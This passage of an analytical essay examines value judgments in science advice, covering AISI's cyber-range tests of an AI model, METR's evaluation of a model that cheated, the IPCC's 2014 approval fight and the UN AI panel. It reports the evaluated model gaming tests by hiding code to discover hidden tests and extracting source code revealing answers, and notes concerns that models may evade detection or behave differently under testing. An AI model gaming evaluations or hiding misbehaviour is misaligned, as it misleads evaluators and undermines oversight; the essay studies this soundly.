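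In *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, Stephen John argues against Betz that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims, so inductive risk remains. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele (2012) accepts that critics had found faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She thinks they have to make value judgments because, in practice, they must communicate their results in a particular form.

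A fixed confidence scale is a good example. Suppose a panel lets its authors choose only "medium" or "high" confidence, and one author's confidence lies between them. If she rounds up, officials may rely on the finding too heavily, and if she rounds down, they may ignore it. Her evidence doesn't determine which error would be worse. Betz could reply that the panel should add more categories or let her explain herself in a note, and this would help. With a fine enough scale, her choice would rarely change a decision. But governments and panels often want the same few words used throughout a report so that readers can compare findings, and an author who wants her finding in the summary has to pick one.

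### Three successes in ten attempts

These choices come up in the tests that AI safety bodies run. In April 2026 the UK's AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a report on a new model from the American company Anthropic. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, from first looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

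Ten attempts are too few to estimate the model's success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Wilson's standard formula gives a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 60 per cent, and a more cautious formula gives about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI published no interval for the success rate. An interval hardly matters for the claim that Mythos *can* finish this attack, because it did so three times, but it matters a lot for a claim about how *often* it would finish.

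The small number of attempts would also have mattered if the model had failed every time. A model with success rate *r* fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>10</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 26 per cent. A result of 0 out of 10 would therefore have excluded only success rates above about 26 per cent, with one-sided 95 per cent confidence. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35 per cent of the time, but an attacker who could run it 20 times would have about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. When a test is this small, a model's failure to finish is weak evidence that it can't, and anyone who treats that failure as reassurance is accepting a considerable risk of missing a real capability.

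The number of attempts was only one of the choices behind the result. AISI also chose a task in which the attacker already had access to the network, no defenders were watching, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. These conditions make the range easier to attack than many real networks. But AISI counted an attempt as a success only if the model completed all 32 steps, and a real criminal might be satisfied with much less than a complete takeover.

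AISI also decided how much effort to allow. It limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos was still making progress as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. A tester who wants to know what a teenager with a small budget could do might stop earlier, but one worried about a hostile government should probably go on for longer.

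What a test shows also depends on whether the model's safeguards, the measures developers use to make it refuse dangerous requests, are on. AISI said that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards in its later tests on Zero Energy, but its April post didn't say which safeguards were on. A test with safeguards on comes closer to showing what an ordinary customer could do, while a test with them off comes closer to showing what someone could do who had stolen the model or found a way round its refusals. Either may be the right thing to measure, but a model's failure at a test with its safeguards on would give little reassurance to someone who expects the model to be stolen.

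The last choice was how to word the inference from the simulated network to real ones. AISI concluded that Mythos was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. About well-defended systems, it wrote that it "cannot say for sure". This is close to what Betz recommends, because in each statement AISI claims little more than the test supports. But "cannot say for sure" is accurate whether the probability that Mythos could attack a well-defended system is 10 per cent or 90 per cent. At 10 per cent, someone who applied the reporting rule with *M* = 20*F* would warn the owners of well-defended systems, and someone who applied it with *M* = *F* would not. AISI could have written, just as truthfully, that it had not shown that Mythos could attack a well-defended system, which many readers would have found more reassuring.

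AISI's caution turned out to be useful. In April Mythos failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Luck could easily explain the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones, but no earlier model had finished Cooling Tower. A tester who had written in April that Mythos could not attack industrial systems would have given readers reassurance that proved false within weeks.

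### Scoring a model that cheats

A success in a test can also be misleading. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried in June 2026 to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that a 50 per cent time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, not how long the model runs.

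Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts that involved cheating as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

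As with the borderline slides in the dioxin study, the best way to count the cheating attempts depends on what one wants to know. A company that needs working software should count an answer obtained by cheating as a failure. A government worried about models getting round restrictions may learn something from the cheating, because Sol found weaknesses that the test's designers had overlooked. But an answer obtained this way doesn't show that Sol could have done the work honestly, so 270 hours probably overstates its programming skill.

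METR published all three results and said that none was a robust measurement, which Betz would presumably approve of. But METR's readers also wanted to know whether Sol was dangerous. METR answered that it didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Its own measurement could not support this answer, so METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

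METR also had to interpret the cheating. It was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's bad behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, but it means that good behaviour in a test could be evidence either of a safer model or of one that is better at hiding bad behaviour. As with the rats on the lowest dose of dioxin, people who agree about the observations can still disagree about which mistake they would rather risk.

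OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said their review had not changed its conclusions, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Readers who think cheating should count as success can use the post's higher estimate and see how much difference it makes. It is harder to apply a different value judgment to METR's conclusion that Sol fell short of the Critical threshold, because METR didn't say how likely it thought a mistake was, or how bad a mistake would have to be before it asked for more evidence.

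## Telling assessment from recommendation

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of a danger threshold, but it did not recommend what to do with the model. Many official panels also promise to assess without recommending, by being *policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive*. The UN's AI panel follows this formula, which comes from the climate panel, the IPCC.

The IPCC was at first expected to make recommendations as well as assess the science. According to Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, the United Nations set it up in 1988 to prepare a "comprehensive review and recommendations", including possible elements of a climate treaty. According to a case study from INGSA (2023), an international network for government science advice, Western scientists dominated climate research, and some developing countries feared that the West would use the IPCC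 to dictate climate policy. In 1990 the treaty negotiations moved to a separate committee, and the IPCC went back to assessing the science and promised to be neutral about policy (INGSA, 2023). This was boundary work, but the pressure for it came from governments, whereas in most of Gieryn's cases scientists were defending their own territory.

### Five kinds of statement

Many sentences in a panel's report are neither findings nor instructions, which makes the formula harder to apply. The table gives examples of five kinds of statement about AI companies' safety frameworks, which describe how the companies will manage risks. The plain finding comes from the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and the other examples are invented.

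| Kind of statement | Example | Does the formula forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain finding | "In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks." | No |
| Finding in evaluative words | "The companies' safety frameworks are insufficient." | Unclear |
| Conditional advice | "To discover dangerous capabilities before a release, let outsiders test the model." | Unclear |
| Map of options | "Governments could leave the frameworks voluntary, make them compulsory, or license models. Here is what each would probably do." | No, but it gives no rule for choosing the options |
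| Recommendation | "Governments should make the frameworks compulsory." | Yes |

"Insufficient" depends on a standard, as "adequate" did in the AISI directors' letter. If the panel names the standard, for example that the frameworks should stop a competent thief from copying a model, the sentence becomes a finding that somebody could check. "Urgent" also contains a value judgment, because it implies that the harm from delay would outweigh the benefit of taking more time. Panels can't avoid such words altogether. In *Cartography of pathways* (2015), the economist Ottmar Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch point out that many ordinary terms in official assessments, including "efficiency", "vulnerability" and "risk", both describe and evaluate.

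Conditional advice has the form "to achieve G, do O". It doesn't recommend G itself, so a reader with other goals can ignore it. But when nearly everyone wants G, as with preventing a catastrophe, the advice has almost the same effect as a recommendation to do O. It also leaves out how O would affect other goals. For example, letting outsiders test a model might delay a useful product or give one more person the chance to steal the model.

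It is hard to argue that the IPCC keeps to plain findings and maps. Lidskog and Sundqvist write in *Political Context* that its hallmark has been to demonstrate "the necessity of climate policy and action" without giving firm political advice. But climate policy is necessary only if one wants to avoid the damage from climate change. Most people do, which may be why the word "necessity" attracts so little attention.

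Governments have disagreed about where conditional advice belongs. IISD's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), a Canadian research institute's record of an IPCC meeting in Berlin, notes that some developing countries wanted to delete a draft's mention of a need to open up markets to develop and spread low-carbon technology, because they considered it prescriptive. Yet the same governments approved a sentence stating that effective action on emissions "will not be achieved if individual agents advance their own interests independently", which is advice to cooperate for anyone who wants effective action.

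### Berlin, 2014

The Berlin meeting is better known for a dispute about factual findings. The IPCC's third working group, which assesses ways of limiting emissions, had written a report of more than 2,000 pages and a draft summary for policymakers. Governments accept the full report as a whole but approve the summary line by line, and a single country can block a sentence. On the first day, delegates agreed to state in the introduction that the report does not recommend any particular option. Switzerland had thought a similar sentence unnecessary because IPCC reports aren't supposed to be prescriptive.

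The trouble began with charts that sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) explains that the charts showed emissions had begun to level off in industrialised countries but were growing fast in upper-middle-income ones. The IPCC authors said that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. They also said that four groups kept the differences within each group small, and that other groupings would hide how little the poorest countries emitted.

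Delegates argued about the charts for three days. *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) names Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia among the objectors. Negotiations on a new climate agreement were due to end in Paris the following year, and these governments feared that the charts would draw attention to the recent growth in their own emissions and away from what rich countries had emitted over two centuries.

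Saudi Arabia also had a scientific objection, which Raman (2014) records in *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report*. Assigning each country permanently to an income group ignores movement between groups. A country that was poor in 1970 and middle-income in 2010 counts as middle-income for all 40 years. The middle-income group will then tend to contain the countries whose economies grew fastest, and one would expect their emissions to have grown fast too. This is a reasonable point about how to read the charts. Bolivia's delegate, by contrast, conceded that the grouping might be appropriate for scientific results but rejected it as unsuitable for making policy.

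On the last day of these talks, the authors offered to remove the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote on methods. Several countries refused, and the delegates deleted the income charts and a chart of emissions by region. The data stayed in the full report and its longer technical summary.

A separate group of delegates cut the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the work on that chapter with Zou Ji, wrote in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) that the group met at about 11 p.m., had two hours to agree on a text, and removed almost 75 per cent of the section. Many of the delegates were themselves climate negotiators, so they were approving a summary of research on their own negotiations. Stavins blamed the procedure for this conflict of interest, not individuals. David Victor, another author of the report,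 told KPBS (2014), a broadcaster in San Diego, that policymakers had "over-stepped their bounds".

The working group's three co-chairs, including Edenhofer, answered Stavins in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They pointed out that the authors had agreed to every word of the approved text, and called the summary scientifically credible. That is a good answer to doubts about what the summary contains, but Stavins was complaining about what it left out.

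Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), who also helped write the report, defended the governments' role. Their paper, *Political implications of data presentation*, argued that approval gives governments part ownership of the summary. A government that has approved a finding cannot easily dismiss it later. They also argued that insulating the authors from governments would probably make the summary less relevant to policy, and they wanted scientists and officials to talk earlier. Victor doubted that this would have helped, because the 38,000 comments on the drafts had given almost no warning of the fight over the charts.

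The IPCC's formula could not settle the dispute, because "Emissions grew fastest in upper-middle-income countries" is a finding and the formula allows it. The objectors treated the sentence as a step in an argument about who should pay. They were right that the authors had chosen the grouping, and that a different one would have drawn attention to different countries. But the deletion left readers with less information than any of the groupings would have. Charts showing two or three groupings side by side would have served them better. An AI panel that needed unanimous approval could have the same trouble with a chart that grouped dangerous capabilities by the developer's home country.

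### Offering a choice

Edenhofer concluded that the IPCC's main difficulty lay in "the entanglements of facts and values", according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014). He wanted scientists to show governments several policies and their consequences, and governments to choose among them.

The American political scientist Roger Pielke had made a similar proposal in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He distinguished *issue advocates*, who argue for one policy, from *honest brokers of policy alternatives*, who set out a range of policies so politicians can choose according to their own values. Pielke accepted that scientists may be advocates if they are open about it. He worried more about *stealth issue advocates*, who present the policy they favour as though science required it.

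After the test on Zero Energy, an honest broker at AISI might have given the prime minister a list of options: leave access to the companies, license the most capable models, pay for better defences in hospitals, or do nothing yet. But nobody can list everything, and whoever makes the list has a good deal of influence over the choice. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". If the broker leaves out an international halt to training because he thinks no government would agree to one, he has made a political forecast on the prime minister's behalf. Including it, though, may make an unrealistic idea look respectable. A committee whose members disagree would probably overlook less than one adviser, and even an incomplete list is easier to challenge than a single recommendation.

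Edenhofer and Kowarsch think listing policies isn't enough, because people may want to change their goals once they see what the policies would do. They reject two common ways of dividing the work between experts and politicians. In the *technocratic* model, experts recommend both the goals and the means. In the *decisionist* model, politicians set the goals and experts find the means. They argue that both models fail because one cannot judge a goal without knowing what it would take to reach it.

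They illustrate this with a hypothetical climate policy. A government wants to keep warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, so it taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy. Farmers respond by growing large amounts of fuel crops. Clearing land for these crops releases greenhouse gases, which undoes part of the benefit, and the crops compete with food crops, which raises food prices. The government now has to add food security to its goals, and it might reconsider the 2°C limit. An adviser who took the original goals as fixed would have had no reason to look at food prices.

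Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want an assessment to have three stages. Researchers and the people affected first define the problem together, including the rival ways of seeing it. The researchers then trace several *policy pathways*, each with its goals, means and side effects, and state which assumptions and values each depends on. After the public has debated the pathways and the government has chosen one, researchers study what the policy did. Edenhofer and Kowarsch compare scientists to mapmakers and politicians to navigators. They admit that the work would be slow and expensive, that many governments don't want their policies evaluated, and that researchers could be biased in choosing the pathways. To reduce that bias, they would involve politicians and others in the choice.

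One objection is that mapping policy options can change which ones governments choose. Many of the IPCC's pathways to 2°C relied on growing plants, burning them for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground, which nobody had done at anything near the necessary scale. *Politics of anticipation*, a study of this episode, concludes that the IPCC has a "world-making" power, because its pathways offer governments visions of the future to act on, even when these depend on speculative technology. Edenhofer and Kowarsch could answer that a good map shows what is uncertain, and the 2014 findings did include warnings about these technologies. But politicians who like a pathway may not pay much attention to the warnings. An AI panel would face this problem with any pathway that relies on safety techniques nobody has invented yet.

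*Climate science advice and values*, a thesis on Edenhofer and Kowarsch's model, argues that scientists still face inductive risk when they leave the final choice to politicians. Somebody has to decide, for instance, whether the evidence that fuel crops raise food prices is strong enough for that effect to go on the model's map of policy options.

### What the AI report promises

The International AI Safety Report gives governments less say over its text than the IPCC does. According to Bengio and colleagues, the government nominees on its advisory panel "provided technical feedback only" on the 2026 edition, so no delegation could have deleted three-quarters of a section. But if Dubash and colleagues' argument about the IPCC also applies here, governments can disown the findings more easily because they never approved them.

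The disclaimers have changed a little over time. The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), carried a notice saying that it synthesized existing research and did not represent the views of its chair, its writers or any government. The 2025 edition had the same purpose. Bommasani, who helped write the interim and 2026 editions, describes it as the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy and thinks it should not also try to form a consensus among scientists. The notice in the 2026 edition says that the report does not *necessarily* represent the views of those people, and that Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for it. The 2026 edition also states, "It does not make specific policy recommendations."

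The report comes close to making a general recommendation, though not a specific one. In the 2026 summary, Bengio and colleagues write that for AI systems to realise their full potential, "risks must be effectively managed". This is conditional advice, which they justify by saying that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption.

In the interim edition, Bengio made the weaker claim that people would be able to enjoy the benefits of AI *safely* only if its risks were managed "appropriately". That is nearly true by definition, since a risk that makes AI unsafe hasn't been managed appropriately. The 2026 version is a claim about how people behave, and it could be false. The same edition reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, and that most efforts to manage its risks are still voluntary,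 so adoption evidently hasn't depended on compulsory rules. A defender of the claim could reply that "full potential" includes uses in which people need more trust, such as medicine, or that one disaster could reverse the trend. Both replies are plausible, but they need evidence, and a reader who takes the sentence as a truism won't ask for it.

The interim edition also mentions technical methods that developers can use and "regulators can require", while warning that they all have limitations. This covers only one policy option. A fuller assessment would also describe what might happen if regulators required nothing.

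Explicit calls for action appear mostly in the forewords, which are signed by ministers, who are entitled to make recommendations. In 2024 Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, wrote that the benefits of AI would require "proactive efforts" to make it safe. In 2026 India's Ashwini Vaishnaw called fair access to computing power and data essential.

### The evidence dilemma

The most influential value judgment in the 2026 edition may be in its explanation of why governments need the report. Bengio and colleagues write that it aims to help policymakers with an *evidence dilemma*. AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society "vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts".

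A defender of the report can say that this describes the position of anyone who must decide before the evidence is in. The EPA was in that position over Alar in 1985. Bengio and colleagues name a drawback of acting early and a drawback of waiting, use "can" for both, and don't say which is worse, so a minister who prefers to wait can quote the passage as easily as one who wants to act. If anything, "acting too early" sounds worse than "waiting", because doing something too early is by definition a mistake. The claim that evidence arrives slowly also has support. According to the 2026 edition, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. If so, waiting may not give a government the evidence it wants.

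A critic can accept all of that and still think that the passage favours early action. It compares a rule that doesn't work with serious harm to society. It does not mention rules that work as intended but keep a useful medical system from patients for years. In terms of the rule for reporting a hazard, it describes a small loss from a false alarm (*F*) and a large loss from a miss (*M*), which makes it reasonable to act at a low probability. "Waiting for conclusive data" is also an extreme position that few governments would take on any issue. Many might want to wait another year for better data, and the passage gives them no reason not to.

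One way to test the wording is to write an equally true sentence that leans the other way: "Acting early can deprive people of valuable treatments, while waiting can allow governments to design rules that work." A minister who read only that sentence would probably feel less hurry. So the dilemma is a fair description of the problem, but the choice of which costs to mention gives it a mild tilt towards acting early. The tilt may be justified. If some of the possible harms are irreversible and most of the rules are easy to repeal, a miss really is worse than a false alarm. But this would be a judgment about how *M* compares with *F*, and the passage doesn't state it as one. The 2026 edition's focus on risks makes it harder to check, because its readers see much more of the evidence about *M* than about *F*. (Critics have wider complaints about the report's scope.)

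The dilemma also looks less severe when governments and companies have options between acting fully and waiting. The 2026 edition reports that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards rather than withholding them or waiting for proof. Vaishnaw's foreword mentions "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to take a certain measure if a test finds a certain capability. A government could do the same. Then it would not have to act on weak evidence today or debate its response after the evidence arrives. It would still have to decide which test result is bad enough to trigger the measure, and a panel that chose the trigger would be making a recommendation.

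## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's AI panel is not allowed to choose a trigger of that kind, because the General Assembly has asked it to assess AI without prescribing policy. A separate meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is meant to discuss what to do about AI. The Assembly created both in a single resolution in August 2025, so they are an unusually direct test of whether scientists can supply the facts while politicians make the decisions.

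The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the rules for the panel and the Dialogue. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, so they don't represent their governments, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They present their "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" annual report at the Dialogue, where governments talk with companies, researchers and campaigners for up to two days. The two co-chairs write a summary of the discussion.

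Neither body may deal with military uses of AI. In its first report, the panel interpreted this as excluding autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological risks. But a model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen could also help an army, so the exclusion divides a single capability according to who uses it. This division isn't scientifically necessary. Governments chose it, but they did so in a public document, so anyone can object to it.

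### What changed in the drafts

Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and published the first version, called the zero draft, in March 2025. *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a notice from that month, describes a 20-member expert committee appointed by the Secretary-General, alongside a second body of 40. The draft also gave the panel a broader mandate. According to the paragraph quoted in a response from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), the panel would assess AI's capabilities as well as its opportunities, risks and impacts, and would identify biases in models and gaps in countries' capacity. That paragraph did not describe the panel's work as non-prescriptive.

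The formula was in the text by early June and remained there through every later round. The second revised draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, also limited the panel to synthesising and analysing existing research. The panel therefore depends on what other people choose to study and publish. This is a serious limit in a field where, as the panel later wrote, government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

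Governments also argued about who would pick the scientists. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the May draft gave the choice to an appointment committee of 20, half elected from governments' nominees and half chosen by the Secretary-General. From June onwards, the text had the Secretary-General propose a list for the Assembly to approve. The second draft only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the third, which the United Nations circulated later in June, required them to. The final resolution requires donations to the panel to be made public but doesn't require the same of candidates' disclosures.

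The paragraph on what governments would do with this work changed the most between versions. Each version mentioned a future review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology.

| Text | What governments would produce |
|---|---|
| Second revised draft, early June 2025 | A chapter on AI governance in the review |
| Third revised draft, late June 2025 | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance, before the review |
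| Fourth revised draft, July 2025 | A negotiated declaration of "common understandings" |
| Adopted resolution, August 2025 | Consultations to agree on "common understandings" |

The two lead negotiators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), sent out the fourth draft on 17 July under a silence procedure, meaning it would pass unless somebody objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. Somebody apparently did, because the adopted text no longer includes the declaration that the United Nations had put in the July version.

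So the limits on the scientists stayed the same, while what was expected of governments in return first grew and then shrank. The adopted paragraph also asks the negotiators to take into account the summaries of the Dialogues and contributions from "other stakeholders", but it doesn't mention the panel's reports. A finding is therefore certain to reach the negotiators only if somebody raises it at the Dialogue and the co-chairs include it in their summary.

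### The vote on the members

The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus. The EU's speaker welcomed this, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. But when the Secretary-General's list of 40 names came up for approval in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

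The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, she wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

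The panel has no power to regulate anything and is not allowed to recommend regulation, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, which concerns who should organise the discussion at all. A government that thinks the UN should have no role in AI will not be reassured to hear that the UN's scientists are impartial. The panel later wrote in its report that it "proceeds from the premise" that the UN is the foremost global forum for cross-border risks on this scale, a premise the United States denies.

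Other delegations accepted the panel and tried to influence it. China asked the members to make a "core issue" of capacity-building, which mostly means helping countries that lack computing power and expertise. Ukraine had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee because of his reported ties to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedure. Each of these interventions could affect which subjects the panel takes up or whether people believe it, though none formally changes its findings.

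### The launch

The panel presented its preliminary report in New York on 1 July 2026. Its co-chairs by then were Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Ressa said at the launch that the members had written the text in about a month and a half.

The report shows some signs of haste. In the executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) credits automated laboratories with a more than tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery. The body of the report gives that figure for data throughput, and collecting data ten times as fast does not necessarily mean finding new materials ten times as fast. The summary also states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared to 1945, while the body gives roughly 60 per cent of employment in the United States since 1940. Both slips make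 AI or its effects on work look a little better than the evidence does, so they don't suggest that the panel was trying to cause alarm. But many officials will read only the summary and miss the more accurate versions in the body.

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke before the co-chairs. He concluded from the report that governments and the public will lose influence over AI if it keeps advancing before countries agree on common rules. He told governments "do not wait". He then left the room out of respect for the panel's independence.

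Guterres is a politician and may recommend what he likes. His argument also needs more than the panel's findings. It assumes that governments and people ought to keep their say over AI, which few would dispute, and that rules written soon would let them keep it, which depends on whether the rules work. The panel describes the evidence on that point as thin. A minister could accept every finding in the report and spend the next year paying for better measurement before writing any rules. (Perhaps Guterres would count that as not waiting. He didn't say what governments should stop waiting to do.)

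The panel's own account of the evidence dilemma makes his conclusion easier to reach. It writes that governments can decide now "with insufficient scientific grounding" or wait until it "might then be too late to intervene". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that acting early may entrench measures that don't work. The UN version mentions harm only from waiting, and describes early action as lacking a proper scientific basis. Ressa put it more evenly when she told reporters that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it.

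People outside the room found it harder to tell the assessment from the message. UN News (2026) reported "do not wait" in its story on the launch. It also ran an explainer by Dickinson (2026), *AI explained*, subtitled *Why the world needs to act now*, which said the panel had concluded that safety rules are struggling to keep pace. The report has a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the United Nations, but no rule stops the United Nations from presenting its own views beside the report.

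### Truth and preferences

Reporters at the launch kept asking what governments should do. One from Al Jazeera asked why the panel hadn't recommended an international body to test models before release. Another, from AFP, said that the climate panel had spent years describing the science and "it didn't work", and asked whether a ban on recommendations was a weakness.

According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, Bengio answered that truth and preferences are "two different kinds of objects" and that mixing them distorts the truth. He said that making recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to supply evidence. He pointed to the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries, and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep science and policy clearly separate. Ressa added that the prescribing would happen in Geneva the following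 week, when the panel handed its report to the Dialogue.

The distinction between findings and recommendations is sound, since whether AI systems deceive their evaluators, for example, doesn't depend on what anybody wants. But delegates at the IPCC's 2014 meeting in Berlin fought largely over findings, so the IPCC's experience doesn't show that a panel can avoid political disputes by making no recommendations.

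Bengio's remarks also show how hard it is to keep preferences out of scientific advice. Asked about urgency, he described a scenario in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress escapes human control. He said he was agnostic about whether this would happen and gave no probability, then said his role was "to raise a warning here that this could happen and we're not ready". A scientist can reasonably give such a warning if missing a real danger would be much worse than raising a false alarm, but his warning depended on that value judgment.

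### How much does the report recommend?

The panel mostly kept its promise. In about 30 of the roughly 750 sentences in its preliminary report, the panel states in its own voice that something should, must or needs to happen. These include advice to readers and researchers, such as to treat companies' claims about deploying AI with caution. About 20 more sentences give conditional advice, usually of the form "this benefit requires that investment". Someone using a looser definition would count more, but would struggle to find enough to call the report a list of demands.

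None of the 30 names a particular government or ministry that has to act, and none is in the executive summary. Some are still easy to find. Two are in the short "main takeaway" paragraphs that open the seven chapters on particular domains, and three come in a row at the end of the section on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. There the panel calls such agents "a step change that demands action".

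The report contains all five kinds of statement that a panel can make, and some that fall between them.

| From the preliminary report | Kind of statement | What the reader has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| "In 2025, 91% of notable AI models originated from the private sector" | Plain finding | A view of which models are notable |
| Current governance instruments are "insufficient" | Finding in evaluative words | What they ought to achieve |
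| "Realizing the full benefits of AI while minimizing its risks requires good governance" | Conditional advice | What makes governance good |
| A comparison of four degrees of openness, from proprietary models to open development | Map of options | How to weigh outside control against misuse |
| A UN-based platform is "one promising option" for regular talks | Map of options, with an endorsement | The drawbacks, and the case for other hosts |
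| The unit of evaluation "must be the deployed system" | Recommendation to evaluators | What the evaluation is for |
| "The most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture" | Recommendation | Why it is more urgent than the others |

The comparison of open and closed models is an example of the panel's best work. The panel describes how much control outsiders get over each type and how well its developer can prevent misuse. It adds that even the developers of closed models, who can do the most to prevent misuse, currently do too little. The panel doesn't say which type is better, so a government that cares most about independence from foreign companies could use the comparison as easily as one that cares most about preventing cyberattacks.

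The panel wants regulators to shift their focus from content moderation to "system architecture", meaning the design of the systems that target, amplify and persuade. Content moderation deals only with individual posts or answers, for instance by deleting a false one. Ressa called this shift the "strongest directional claim in our report".

In one study that the panel cites, further training made a language model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changes to its instructions increased its persuasiveness by up to 27 per cent. Another finding is that false claims from such models persuade people as well as true ones do. These findings suggest that a model's design strongly affects how it persuades people. They don't show that regulating design would work, or that the matter is more urgent than, say, the security of hospitals, and they don't address the risks of regulation. The panel also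 cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter control of the media. Someone worried by that result might hesitate to give governments more power over how models persuade.

At the end of the report, the panel lists subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". One is whether governance instruments work, where the evidence "remains thin". Another is how people's individual dealings with AI add up to effects on whole societies, such as the gradual loss of a shared sense of what is true. The recommendation about system architecture depends on the answers to both questions. It may still be right, since governments often have to act on thin evidence, but the panel must then have judged that the danger justifies acting despite the uncertainty. The takeaway paragraph gives the conclusion, but the doubts appear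 eight pages later.

The panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument and reports that hardly any come with a measure of their effect. This weakens the statement that "Most instruments needed already exist; the open question is how to apply them," because if nobody knows whether the instruments work, it is difficult to know that most of the necessary ones exist.

"The unit of evaluation must be the deployed system" looks more like a point of method. An AI agent's behaviour depends on its tools and users as well as on the model, so a test of the model alone can mislead. But AISI's hacking test on Zero Energy, with the safeguards off, was useful even though it didn't test the product customers get. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, also have no single deployed system to test before release, because other people will build thousands. The word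 "must" is too strong unless one has already decided which danger to look for.

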